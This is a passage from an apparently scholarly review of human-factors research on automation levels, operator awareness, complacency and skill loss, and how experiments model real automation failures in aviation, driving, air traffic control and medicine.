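The contrast with −.34 is also less informative than it looks, because that average includes the two Berlin experiments and shrinks to about −.17 without them. The comparison is therefore between one laboratory's results and everyone else's, which differ in many ways besides the boundary. The boundary was also the only one of several possible factors that stood out, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

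A correlation of −.90 does not mean greater harm than one of −.34. Reichenbach and colleagues, for example, compared two aids, and with only two conditions a negative correlation must be −1, however large or small the difference.

The values in the awareness column are evidence against the proposed reason for the boundary. If people stay aware because they choose the action themselves, the experiments that cross the boundary should show an especially large loss of awareness. Only three of those six experiments have a value for awareness, and they average −.24, a smaller loss than the −.32 average for the other eight experiments that measured it.

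### Where the drop came in Berlin

Manzey and colleagues divided 56 students into four groups of 14. The students supervised a simulated system that controlled the air in a space capsule. When a part such as a valve broke, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the air within limits by hand for the minute the repair took.

One group did all of this unaided. A second group received the diagnosis from an analysis aid. A third group received the diagnosis and a list of actions from a selection aid, and had to carry out the actions themselves. The fourth group received the same information from an implementation aid, which carried out the actions as soon as the student confirmed them.

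Everybody worked by hand in the first of five 40-minute blocks. The aids ran for the next three and were removed for the last. Comparing the first and last blocks shows that the harm began with the step up to implementation. Students who had used the analysis or selection aid kept the oxygen level within its limits better in the last block than in the first, presumably through practice, while those who had used the implementation aid did slightly worse.

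Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak. They combined the analysis and selection groups because neither had received help carrying out actions, and the difference was then significant (p < .05). They found no sign that any aid had harmed the students' ability to diagnose faults by hand.

The students with the selection aid had gone two hours without having to work out what to do about a fault, yet they recovered about as well as students who had worked it out every time. The implementation group had lost practice at stabilising the system. The −.82 in the table fits this reading, because the ranking method gives that value when the first two of three aids tie and only the last is worse. This result is evidence of a drop one stage after selection, although the meta-analysis counts it in favour of a boundary at selection.

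One possible defence of the boundary is that students had spent hours learning the procedure for each fault, so they may have had little left to choose once they had the diagnosis. The routine results support this. Students took an average of 28.3 seconds to order the right repair with the analysis aid, 28.5 with the selection aid and 20.9 with the implementation aid, so the recommendations seem to have added almost nothing. An aid that takes over a trivial choice is a poor test of what happens when an aid takes over a hard one. The experiment therefore leaves open whether harm begins at selection in tasks where selection is difficult.

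At the end of the fourth block, all three aids gave a wrong diagnosis. Six of the fourteen students with the analysis aid followed it, as did seven with the selection aid and five with the implementation aid. These differences are not significant, though a difference of 30 percentage points could easily go undetected in groups this small. Thirteen of the fourteen students working unaided identified the same fault correctly. In this experiment, receiving a diagnosis from a machine was enough to make people vulnerable to a wrong one, and the machine's other functions made no measurable difference.

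That probably also explains the −.71 for awareness. With four conditions, this value arises only if the condition at one end of the scale differs from the other three, which tie. That condition was most likely manual work, since the analysts counted following wrong advice as lost awareness. If so, awareness dropped with the analysis aid, well before the supposed boundary, and did not drop further after it.

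The sleep-loss experiment provides even less evidence about where the drop occurs. It did not test the selection aid, so the harm could have begun when the machine recommended actions or when it carried them out. Thirty-two students worked with either the analysis or the implementation aid, once during the day and once after more than 20 hours awake. Students with the implementation aid had more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day, while those with the analysis aid did not. The statistical support is borderline (p = .05 for the time taken to identify faults and p < .09 for keeping the oxygen within limits).

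Recovery does not always get worse when the machine carries out actions instead of only recommending them. In an earlier experiment with essentially the same task, Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People recovered better after using the second aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues point out that the veto came with a fixed waiting period, which gave people time to check, and that strong practice effects also confounded the comparison. The result suggests that time for checking matters, perhaps as much as the stage of automation.

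### Wrong information and wrong instructions

The best evidence that the harm begins when the machine recommends actions comes from experiments not included in the −.90 figure. In these experiments, the aid kept running but was sometimes wrong, and researchers tested whether wrong instructions misled people more than wrong information did.

Crocoll and Coury gave people information about an aircraft's status, a recommendation or both. All the aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, performance suffered more among people who had received recommendations than among those who had received only status information.

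Sarter and Schroeder found the same with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who confuses the two can make things worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also showed what to do.

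Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was larger with the command display, and also when pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition. Manzey and colleagues add that pilots often followed the display even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it was wrong.

This is good evidence that wrong commands can be more dangerous than wrong status information. But inaccurate status displays also pushed performance below that of pilots flying without help, so the result does not show that the danger begins with commands. With only one status display and one command display to compare, the result fits a gradual decline across levels of automation as well as it fits a sharp drop when the machine begins recommending actions.

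Rovira and colleagues came closer to testing this because they included several degrees of automation that recommended actions. Eighteen people had to match enemy targets with friendly units. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others gave progressively more specific advice on which pairing to choose. When the automation was right 80 per cent of the time, its mistakes reduced decision accuracy more with any of the three advisory aids than with the information aid. The loss was largest when the aid named a single best choice.

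One would expect that pattern if performance drops at a boundary and declines somewhat further beyond it. However, when the automation was right only 60 per cent of the time, people made worse decisions after the information aid's mistakes too. The boundary may therefore depend on an aid being reliable enough for people to stop questioning it.

These three experiments support the practical advice better than they support the reason given for it. The generation effect concerns what people remember and understand from making choices themselves, but a pilot can obey a wrong command without having forgotten anything. The command is one step closer to action than the status display, so the pilot has one fewer chance to notice that it makes no sense. A pilot who reads "tailplane ice" on a status display still has to recall the right response, and may stop to wonder whether the aircraft is behaving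 as it should.

### The robotic arm again

*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok, 2014) reports an experiment in which some people steered a robotic arm along a recommended path. Recommending a path is support for selecting an action. If the harm begins with this kind of support, the recommendation should have caused much of the harm when the path was wrong, because people would have stopped planning their own.

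In the experiment by Li and colleagues, performance dropped sharply when the automation went from selecting actions to carrying them out with the autopilot, as it had in Berlin, and not when the machine began recommending actions. They concluded that a medium stage of automation seems preferable because it gives enough help in routine work and avoids potentially catastrophic outcomes. Their medium condition is on the dangerous side of the boundary drawn by the meta-analysis, which Wickens co-wrote.

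The arm study and the aircraft icing study give conflicting results for wrong instructions. This may be because people steering the arm had more time to catch the mistake. They could watch the arm approach the table as it moved along a line and stop it at any point, whereas a pilot who has responded to the wrong kind of ice may not get a chance to correct the error. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same task at different speeds.

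Hancock's flight simulator experiment with pilots separated the same two stages. The pilots responded more slowly to their other instruments when the computer both selected and fired the weapon than when it only selected it, even though Hancock had told them to keep watching and that they would have to report how many targets the system had destroyed correctly. The result concerns attention during the task, not recovery after a failure.

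### Tracking ships from a submarine

The most useful later tests come from Shayne Loft's group in Australia, which had no part in the meta-analysis and used a new task. Students tracked ships around a simulated submarine, classified each ship from its movements and marked where it would come closest.

In *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*, Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft (2017) tested automation that helped students gather and analyse information but made no decisions. When it ran continuously, students performed better and reported less workload, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse at a manual task that used similar information. Across three experiments, students with continuous automation never had significantly more trouble than other students when they had to return to manual work.

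These results partly support the idea that the harm begins when the machine recommends actions. Automating analysis did not measurably harm recovery, as Onnasch and colleagues would expect. But the students' awareness fell even though they still made every decision themselves. The results also show that people can lose awareness, at least as these tests measure it, without recovering noticeably worse.

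*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore et al., 2020) directly compared automation that supported information acquisition and analysis with automation that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared or gave wrong advice.

The recommendations improved performance and reduced workload compared with both the simpler version and no automation. They showed no additional harm to awareness or to the return to manual work, and students coped when the recommendations were wrong. The simpler version reduced awareness compared with no automation. These results support neither a boundary where harm begins nor a gradual decline. Some of them are null results, so a small harm from recommendations remains possible, but a sharp rise in harm at this point should have been visible.

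*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore et al., 2022) compared automation that recommended actions with automation that carried them out. Late in the task, the automation began to classify ships wrongly. Students whose automation carried out the classifications were less likely to notice than those who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified ships less accurately than students who had worked without automation.

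However, implementation did not reduce awareness, and the students managed as well as the others when they had to return to manual work, but they were worse at noticing the mistake. That makes sense if carrying out a recommendation requires a person to look at each ship at least once, while an automatic classification can stay on the screen unseen.

The evidence therefore suggests that the safer design depends on which failure designers fear. If people might immediately act on a wrong instruction, as with the icing displays, it may be safer to show them the state of the system and leave the choice to them. If people might miss an error or lose a manual skill, most of the experiments suggest keeping them involved in carrying out the actions. A nurse who sets an infusion pump by hand on a program's advice may be hardly more likely to lose that skill than one who works out the dose alone, but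 the advice can still be wrong.

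## Whether lost awareness, misplaced trust or lost skill causes poor recovery

Operators may cope badly with a failure because they do not know the system's current state, because they have stopped checking it, or because they can no longer do the task well by hand. After an accident, investigators can plausibly blame all three. A designer needs to know which matters most, because a better display may restore awareness but will not restore a faded skill.

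### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When the harm should appear | Which failures it should affect most | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | Within minutes | Those that leave little time to work out what is happening | Information, or time to catch up |
| Misplaced trust | Once the automation has seemed reliable | Those that nothing announces | A reason to expect a failure |
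| Lost skill | After a long spell without practice | Those that leave a difficult task to do by hand | Practice |

If a driver brakes late after using an automated car for an hour, the cause must be something other than lost skill, because an hour is too short a time to forget how to brake.

Awareness and trust are harder to separate. Suppose an infusion pump stops and sounds a loud alarm. A nurse who trusted the pump and had not checked it all morning learns of the failure at once, but does not know how the patient was doing before the alarm. Misplaced trust can therefore cause lost awareness. Awareness can also fade in people who keep watching, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to passive processing.

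Psychologists call awareness a mediator if automation reduces it and the reduction then worsens recovery. In the simplest analysis:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here *a* is the amount by which automation changes awareness, and *b* is how much recovery changes with awareness among people with the same automation. Suppose more automation lowers scores on an awareness test by 10 points, and people recover half a second later for each point they lose. Awareness then accounts for 10 × 0.5 = 5 seconds of delay. If the total delay is 12 seconds, the other 7 seconds must come from something else.

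Experimenters can measure *a*, the effect of automation on awareness, well by randomly assigning people to different levels of automation. They usually cannot assign awareness at random, so *b* is a correlation between awareness and recovery. More able or more careful people may both be more aware and recover faster. If so, raising someone's awareness would help less than calculated.

### Whether people who know less recover worse

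Only five of the eleven experiments on awareness in the 2014 meta-analysis found less awareness with more automation, so even that link is uncertain.

Some of that evidence is also circular, because the analysts counted certain errors as lost awareness. The value for the Berlin experiment by Manzey and colleagues probably reflects such errors. Without that experiment, the average changes from −.29 to −.25 and the one-tailed p value rises from .05 to about .09.

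Seven of the experiments have values for both awareness and return-to-manual performance. In experiments where awareness fell more with automation, return-to-manual performance also tended to get worse, with a correlation of about .67 (p ≈ .10). The clearest exception is the sleep-loss experiment, which has the most negative value possible for return-to-manual performance and zero for awareness. Comparing experiments can't show that the people who lost awareness were the ones who recovered badly.

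*Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009) reports an experiment in which people controlled air traffic with automation that acquired information, analysed it, selected actions or carried them out. When the automation was unreliable, people whose automation only acquired information detected an upcoming collision sooner than people using any of the other three types. Lower awareness statistically accounted for the other groups' delay.

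*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* appears to describe the same experiment. It reports 72 participants and traces the delay to awareness of altitude and destination. Both matter for predicting a collision, so the result is more convincing than a link with a general awareness score would be. But the study tested several aircraft attributes, so one or two could stand out by chance.

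The experiment measured awareness by how closely people monitored each attribute. That is close to measuring how much they checked, so the result may support the trust explanation as much as the awareness one. The first drop in performance also came between acquiring and analysing information, a stage earlier than the boundary the 2014 analysts proposed.

Clark and colleagues (2017) also found a correlation between awareness and the time people took to regain manual control after a problem with the automation. This evidence has the same weakness, because the researchers did not assign people to different levels of awareness.

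The submarine experiments from Shayne Loft's group fit less well with the idea that automation worsens recovery by reducing awareness. In one set, awareness fell without measurably worse recovery, and in a later experiment students overlooked more errors without a measurable fall in awareness. The experiments could have missed small effects, but they make it unlikely that lost awareness is the only way automation leads to poor recovery.

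### Where the freed attention goes

Endsley argues that automation can raise awareness by giving people more time to look around, but that the gain disappears once other tasks take up that time. This would help explain why awareness rose in the coloured-box experiment, where the students had no second task.

Driving is a good test because drivers can spend the attention that automation frees on the road or on something else. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, reviewed experiments on two kinds of system. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car in front while the driver steers. They call the second kind highly automated driving, and it controls both speed and steering.

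On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with high automation. In some of these studies, drivers also did tasks on a display inside the car. They completed 12 per cent more tasks with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161 per cent more with high automation. The difference between the two systems is probably so large because drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer and cannot look away for long.

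Ma and Kaber tested awareness by freezing a driving simulation and asking drivers questions. Drivers using adaptive cruise control answered 83 per cent correctly, compared with 68 per cent for manual drivers, with nine people in each group. With high automation, awareness depended on what the driver was doing. In a real military convoy, McDowell and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 5.75 seconds to spot targets beside the road when the vehicle drove itself, compared with 7.45 seconds when they drove it. De Winter and colleagues call this improvement "super situation awareness".

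Barnard and Lai found the reverse in a simulator study of only six drivers, who did visual tasks such as reading a map. With high automation, the drivers noticed 63 per cent of the sheep and police cars that suddenly appeared at the roadside, against 77 per cent when they drove manually.

These results fit Endsley's argument, but they come from different experiments, with different vehicles and instructions. Researchers could test the argument better by randomly assigning drivers of the same automated car either to watch the road or to do another task, and giving manual drivers the same two instructions. This would show whether doing another task reverses the effect of automation.

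Many drivers turn to other activities during automated driving when they are free to do so. Carsten and colleagues found that people in a simulator used a DVD player for 32.5 per cent of the time with high automation and 2.6 per cent when driving manually. Omae and colleagues had 30 people ride in a real automated car on a test track, and eight fell asleep even though they had been told that the steering might fail.

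De Winter and colleagues also reviewed how drivers responded to emergencies. They classed a slow response as a sign of poor awareness, which again makes the reasoning circular. The responses are still useful evidence about recovery. In most of the emergency studies reviewed, drivers using automation were slower to respond or more likely to crash. The experiments in the paper's workload analysis lasted about an hour on average and never more than three, which is too short for anyone to lose the ability to drive.

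Damböck and colleagues came closest to showing why drivers recover poorly. They measured the time between a driver's first glance at a hazard and pressing the brake. When the car in front braked hard and the automatic speed control failed, drivers took 1.60 seconds with high automation and 0.85 seconds when driving manually. The difference was similar when an animal ran onto the road.

Looking away can't explain those delays, because timing began only once the driver had looked. The drivers may have needed time to understand the scene or to move a foot to the pedal. They may also have waited to see whether the car would brake by itself, which would be a problem of trust. This experiment doesn't show which of these caused the delays.

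The amount of warning drivers get strongly affects how well they recover. Flemisch and colleagues made the automation fail two seconds before a curve and sounded a warning only then, and none of the five drivers stayed on the road. Gold and colleagues warned inattentive drivers five or seven seconds before they would have reached a stationary object, and the drivers avoided it. Those with five seconds were less likely than those with seven to check their mirrors, and more likely to brake instead of steering round the object. These results are consistent with people needing time to rebuild their awareness, but the extra seconds also give them more time to physically respond.

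### Trust and the decision to check

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives the main account of what happens before the failure, explaining complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people move attention away from the one that the automation handles well. If nothing goes wrong, they feel reassured and check it even less.

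The account builds on an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). People steered a cursor and managed a fuel system while automation monitored engine gauges for them. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between higher and lower for others. People whose automation had constant reliability missed far more of its failures. This difference disappeared when people only had to monitor the gauges.

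This is causal evidence, because the experimenters set both the reliability of the automation and the number of tasks. It also counts against the idea that complacent people are simply lazy or careless, since similar people monitored well when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

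People can also look at the right information without paying attention to it. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who opened the readings that contradicted a decision aid and still followed its advice. Counting how often people look at the raw data therefore underestimates how often their attention fails.

A driving-simulator experiment by Young shows how much expectation matters. The automation failed without a clear warning just as the car in front began to brake. Of the 44 drivers, 16 responded the first time this happened and 36 the second time. They are unlikely to have become much better at braking between the two trials, but they now knew that the automation could fail. They may also have learned to recognise the scenario. The kind of automation made little difference, since 27 drivers responded when adaptive cruise control failed and 25 when the more automated system did.

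In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 articles (1,482 participants) that compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching. Most automated cars on sale when they wrote still required this supervision.

Drivers looked away from the road more with partial automation, by about half a standard deviation (a medium effect). This increase did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. The results for other activities, such as texting or using the radio, were less consistent. These activities increased by .76 of a standard deviation in three simulator samples, but the increase in seven samples from real roads was small and not significant (.11). The pooled increase of .28 therefore depends heavily on the three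 simulator samples, and there were signs of publication bias.

Overall, mental workload hardly differed between manual and partially automated driving. When drivers had another task to do in both modes, they rated manual driving as more demanding by .58 of a standard deviation. Without another task, the difference was close to zero. Supervising a car seems to take about as much effort as driving it, and automation seems to make driving feel easier mainly when people have something else to do.

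Drivers' behaviour may change with experience in a way these averages don't show. Naujoks and colleagues found no overall increase in activities other than driving among 32 drivers on real roads, but drivers already familiar with partial automation did more of them when they used it. This fits the expectation that complacency grows as automation proves reliable. But people who buy and use such systems may already differ from other drivers.

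The analysis by Vasta and Biondi did not combine results on awareness or recovery, so it covers only the first part of the causal chain. A glance away from the road can be harmless if it is short and the driver has picked a quiet moment. In a simulator experiment by Kircher and colleagues, included in the 2014 review, drivers took back control when the automation was likely to reach its limits and left it on when it could probably handle the situation. Some drivers evidently trust automation about as much as its abilities justify.

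### Whether professionals lose their skills

An hour in a simulator is too short to test whether automation erodes a skill that took years to acquire, so researchers have studied professionals who use automation every working day.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without the map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising instrument failures.

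Pilots who reported more mind-wandering while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. This suggests that some of what looks like lost skill may come from inattention, either because distracted pilots get less mental practice or because they lose track of the flight. However, this is only a correlation, and the study included just 16 pilots.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand, using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

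The two results are compatible, because a pilot can fly less precisely and still fly acceptably. But neither shows how much automation contributes. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings of any kind than short-haul pilots, and would do so even without an autopilot. Pilots were also not assigned to long-haul or short-haul routes at random.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres over time. In a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctors worked with or without it depending on the date of the examination.

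The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained after they adjusted for recorded differences between the patients.

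This result is worrying, but the study's design cannot show that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not assign doctors or centres to go without AI, so another change over those months, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could be responsible. Even in examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than before the doctors had the system. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, something besides lost skill was probably lowering the rate.

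Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they continued to do some without AI throughout. Three months seems a short time for such a practised skill to fade. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to point things out, and searched less actively when it was off. Retraining might help in either case, but a changed habit might also disappear within days of working without AI. A longer study could check whether the detection rate recovers.

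Randomised evidence on lost skill comes mainly from novices, such as the Berlin students who did slightly worse by hand after an aid had carried out repairs for them. Their result fits the skill explanation well, but the students had learned the task only hours earlier. A newly learned skill may fade much faster than a pilot's, or fail to develop at all.

### Which states predict recovery

In the air traffic experiment, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task on a scale from 1 to 10 every three minutes. Griffiths and colleagues then tested whether the ratings shortly before a failure predicted how the student would deal with it.

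The analysis tests separately whether students who are generally more tired than others recover worse, and whether a given student recovers worse when more tired than usual. The second test compares each student only with themselves, which rules out stable differences between people, such as ability, as an explanation.

Students resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. A one-point rise in workload divided the odds of resolving a conflict by 1.75. A student who normally resolved 80 per cent of such conflicts would then resolve about 70 per cent. A one-point rise in fatigue divided the odds by 1.40. Students who were more tired than the other students also resolved fewer conflicts.

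When a student's trust in the automation rose by a point, the odds of resolving a missed conflict increased by a factor of 1.36, though we would expect them to fall if trust made students complacent. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students who trusted the automation more had learned to predict what it would do.

Poor monitoring may also have caused low trust. If a student overlooked a conflict and two aircraft came too close, an alarm sounded, which gave the student a reason to trust the automation less. The student may also have been monitoring poorly for a while and still been doing so at the next failure.

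An earlier experiment by the same group, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), found that rising trust slowed students' responses if their trust was already average or high. It also found that growing fatigue sped up responses among students who were less tired than average. The 2025 experiment reproduced neither result, although it tested as many students with the same automation. Ratings of trust and fatigue are therefore not yet reliable enough to decide when a system should take over or hand back work.

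The 2025 results also show that a plausible mediator may explain very little. Students with more automation trusted it more, by .95 of a standard deviation, and were slower to resolve the conflicts it missed. But when the analysis controlled for the degree of automation, students who trusted it more were not significantly slower. In the earlier formula, *a* was large but *b* was close to zero, so trust accounted for little or none of the delay.

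Workload and fatigue do not explain the delay any better. In the combined analysis, they predicted whether students resolved a conflict but not how quickly. The degree of automation affected students' speed but not whether they resolved the conflict. Engagement may be an exception. It was slightly lower in the group with more automation (p = .05), and in that group, more engaged students responded 3.39 seconds faster for each extra point of engagement. But engagement did not predict response time when the researchers analysed both groups together.

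About 85 per cent of the variation in response time was between failures faced by the same student, and only 15 per cent was between students. A stable lack of skill in some students could therefore explain only a small part of the variation. Some of the variation between failures must come from the conflicts themselves, since some were easier to spot than others. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment cannot show whether it explains the delay.

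### What experimenters have varied

Reduced checking has the best causal support. When experimenters created conditions that reduce checking, by making automation more consistently reliable and adding competing tasks, people missed more failures. This applies mainly to failures that occur without an alert. The evidence concerns how people direct their attention, and is much weaker for self-reported feelings of trust.

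Experiments support only the first step of the lost-awareness explanation, that automation changes awareness. Some show that automation reduces awareness, others show that it increases awareness, and the driving research gives a good reason why both can happen. The evidence that awareness affects recovery is correlational. To test this second step, experimenters could give all participants the same automation and brief half of them on the current situation just before the automation fails. If the briefed participants recovered better without any extra time or warning, awareness would have caused the improvement.

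The causal evidence on lost skill covers only a few hours, and the evidence from working professionals is observational. Airlines could get better evidence fairly easily by randomly assigning some pilots to fly more approaches by hand for several months, then testing everyone in a simulator. The test would need to cover navigation and diagnosis as well as aircraft control, because the pilots in the 747 simulator had more trouble with the mental tasks than with controlling the aircraft.

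## Whether experiments test the failures that happen in practice

In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the automation missed one in five conflicts, a total of six misses in 90 minutes. The misses were all alike, and the students could not find out why they happened. An airline pilot may go years without a serious automation failure, and when one comes, it may start in a sensor the pilot cannot check. If people cope differently with these two situations, an experiment can correctly measure the effect of more automation and still mislead cockpit designers.

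### Three types of failure

Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure, as their argument over the stuck nuclear valve showed. The Society of Automotive Engineers uses something like a narrow definition, which requires the automation itself to malfunction. Under that definition, a car that hands back the steering because its sensors cannot read the lane markings in bad weather has not failed. Sebok and Wickens used a broad definition in 2017, which counts any behaviour the user did not expect as a failure.

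Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that both extremes limit what models of human performance can explain. They propose three types of failure instead.

| Type | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A single automatic function breaks down by itself | Loss of power, a programming error, broken hardware |
| Systemic failure | Parts that depend on each other work badly together | Wrong data from a sensor, two automatic systems acting against each other |
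| Interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people using it | Hidden modes, misleading advice |

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, shows how a systemic failure can develop. A faulty radio altimeter indicated that the Boeing 737 was almost on the ground. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the automatic throttle wrongly entered the mode for the last moments of a landing and reduced power. Its designers intended it to reduce power when an aircraft was about to touch down, but the autopilot was still flying the approach.

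MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. The original version acted when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It kept repeating the command while all three conditions held. In the Lion Air crash of October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, the sensor gave a wrong reading, and the pilots' instruments did not display that reading.

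Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist for runaway trim, which is uncommanded movement of the control that holds the nose up or down. But the faulty sensor also set off other alarms and instrument errors, and according to van Paassen and colleagues, the pilots were already trying to diagnose those when MCAS began to act. An experiment in which one aid stops and everything else works would not reproduce these conditions.

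MCAS is also hard to place on a scale of automation. It operated only when the autopilot was off, so the crews were already flying by hand when it intervened. A scale that ranks autopilot above manual flight would put these flights at the low end, even though a computer was moving a flight control without asking the crew.

### Where one type ends and another begins

Skraaning and Jamieson place the Turkish Airlines crash under two types of failure. It was a systemic failure because the automation was operating outside the conditions it was designed for, and an interaction breakdown because the throttle entered a mode the pilots did not expect. Loft asked how an elementary failure that produces wrong output differs from an interaction breakdown that produces misleading advice. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the first is a loss of function and the second a weakness in the design. A pilot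 looking at a wrong instruction may not be able to tell which of the two has occurred.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, suggests using the types as labels, so a failure can have more than one. Chiou also points out that the label may influence whom investigators blame. "Automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenge" to the operator, while the organisation that never tested the combination may escape notice.

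Van Paassen and colleagues prefer to classify failures by how the automation goes wrong. They distinguish broken equipment, situations the designer did not foresee, poor coordination with people, and interference among several automatic systems. After a door plug failed on a 737 MAX, a device opened the cockpit door in response to the drop in cabin pressure. The door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. The device worked as designed, but its designers had apparently not considered the lavatory door.

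Overlap between failure types does little harm if experimenters use the types as a list of things to try, as Skraaning and Jamieson intended. It is a bigger problem if researchers want to compare how people respond to each type, because two laboratories could classify the same failure differently.

### What driving researchers have tested

Skraaning and Jamieson had complained that experimenters rely almost entirely on sudden, unexplained losses of function. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) checked this for driving by reviewing 164 studies and sorting 93 failures into the three types. They classed 82 as interaction breakdowns, in which the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Another 22 were takeovers that could have resulted from an elementary failure. Only two were systemic failures. (The numbers add up to more than 93, so some failures must count under more than one type.)

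The review supports the complaint that researchers test too few kinds of failure, but not the claim about which kind they overuse. Many of the studies also used similar takeover scenarios. Kanaan and Donmez suggest that researchers may test so little variety because they don't know how new systems will fail, lack the resources to stage anything more realistic, don't need variety to answer their question, or choose what is convenient.

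Two out of 93 experiments is very few, but we would also need to know how often each type of failure occurs on the road to judge how poorly the experiments reflect failures there.

### Whether the type of failure changes the response

Endsley objects that there is no evidence people respond differently to the different failures on Skraaning and Jamieson's list. If people respond to them all in the same way, it hardly matters that experimenters have neglected some. Skraaning and Jamieson agree that this evidence is missing, and Halden's experiments on systemic failures are meant to supply some of it.

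Older research shows that pilots' responses depend on the failure, though not necessarily on its type. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which autopilots failed during final approach. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures (18 per cent) when the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, and 5 of 216 (2 per cent) when it drifted off course by a quarter of a degree per second. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect a stopped autopilot and 7.2 seconds to detect a drifting one.

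Beringer and Harris (1997) found an even wider range of response times among 24 pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded within 5 seconds when a motor rolled the aircraft rapidly, but took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes when the attitude indicator slowly drifted.

Most of these would count as elementary failures, so the differences arise largely within one type. They seem to depend on how noticeable the failure is. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) similarly concludes that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the display shows what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. That would make the three types less useful for predicting people's responses, but a systemic failure could still be especially hard to notice if the same bad data feeds both the automation and the display.

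People's beliefs about what has failed can also matter. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes a 2021 experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three took photographs with a simulated drone. One member of each team was an experimenter playing an artificial teammate that sometimes misunderstood requests. At other times, a display stopped giving location information.

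When the display failed, people passed the missing information to each other. When the supposed artificial teammate failed, they could succeed only by repeating the request, and many gave up and moved on to the next target. Some assumed the mistake was their own because they expected the machine to be right. This is some evidence against Endsley's objection, but people also had different options in the two failures. They could replace a missing location themselves, but they needed the teammate to act.

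An experiment that measures the seconds between a breakdown and a response cannot capture failures that have no clear beginning. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, people monitored aids that became less reliable without any signal. They were more likely to report a failure when the loss of reliability was larger and when they had monitored the aid for longer. An aid that started out 90 per cent reliable had to deteriorate further than one in the comparison condition before they reported a failure, at least after they had been monitoring for a while.

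### Whether controlling the system helps people notice

Research on how automation affects failure detection also has conflicting results. Gawron describes experiments by Kessel and Wickens in which people either followed a moving target by hand or watched a computer do it. Those controlling by hand detected changes in the system faster and more accurately.

Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the opposite with 15 professional pilots landing in a simulator with no visibility. The pilots took longer to detect a failure in the part of the flight they were controlling by hand, and every failure they missed was in that part.

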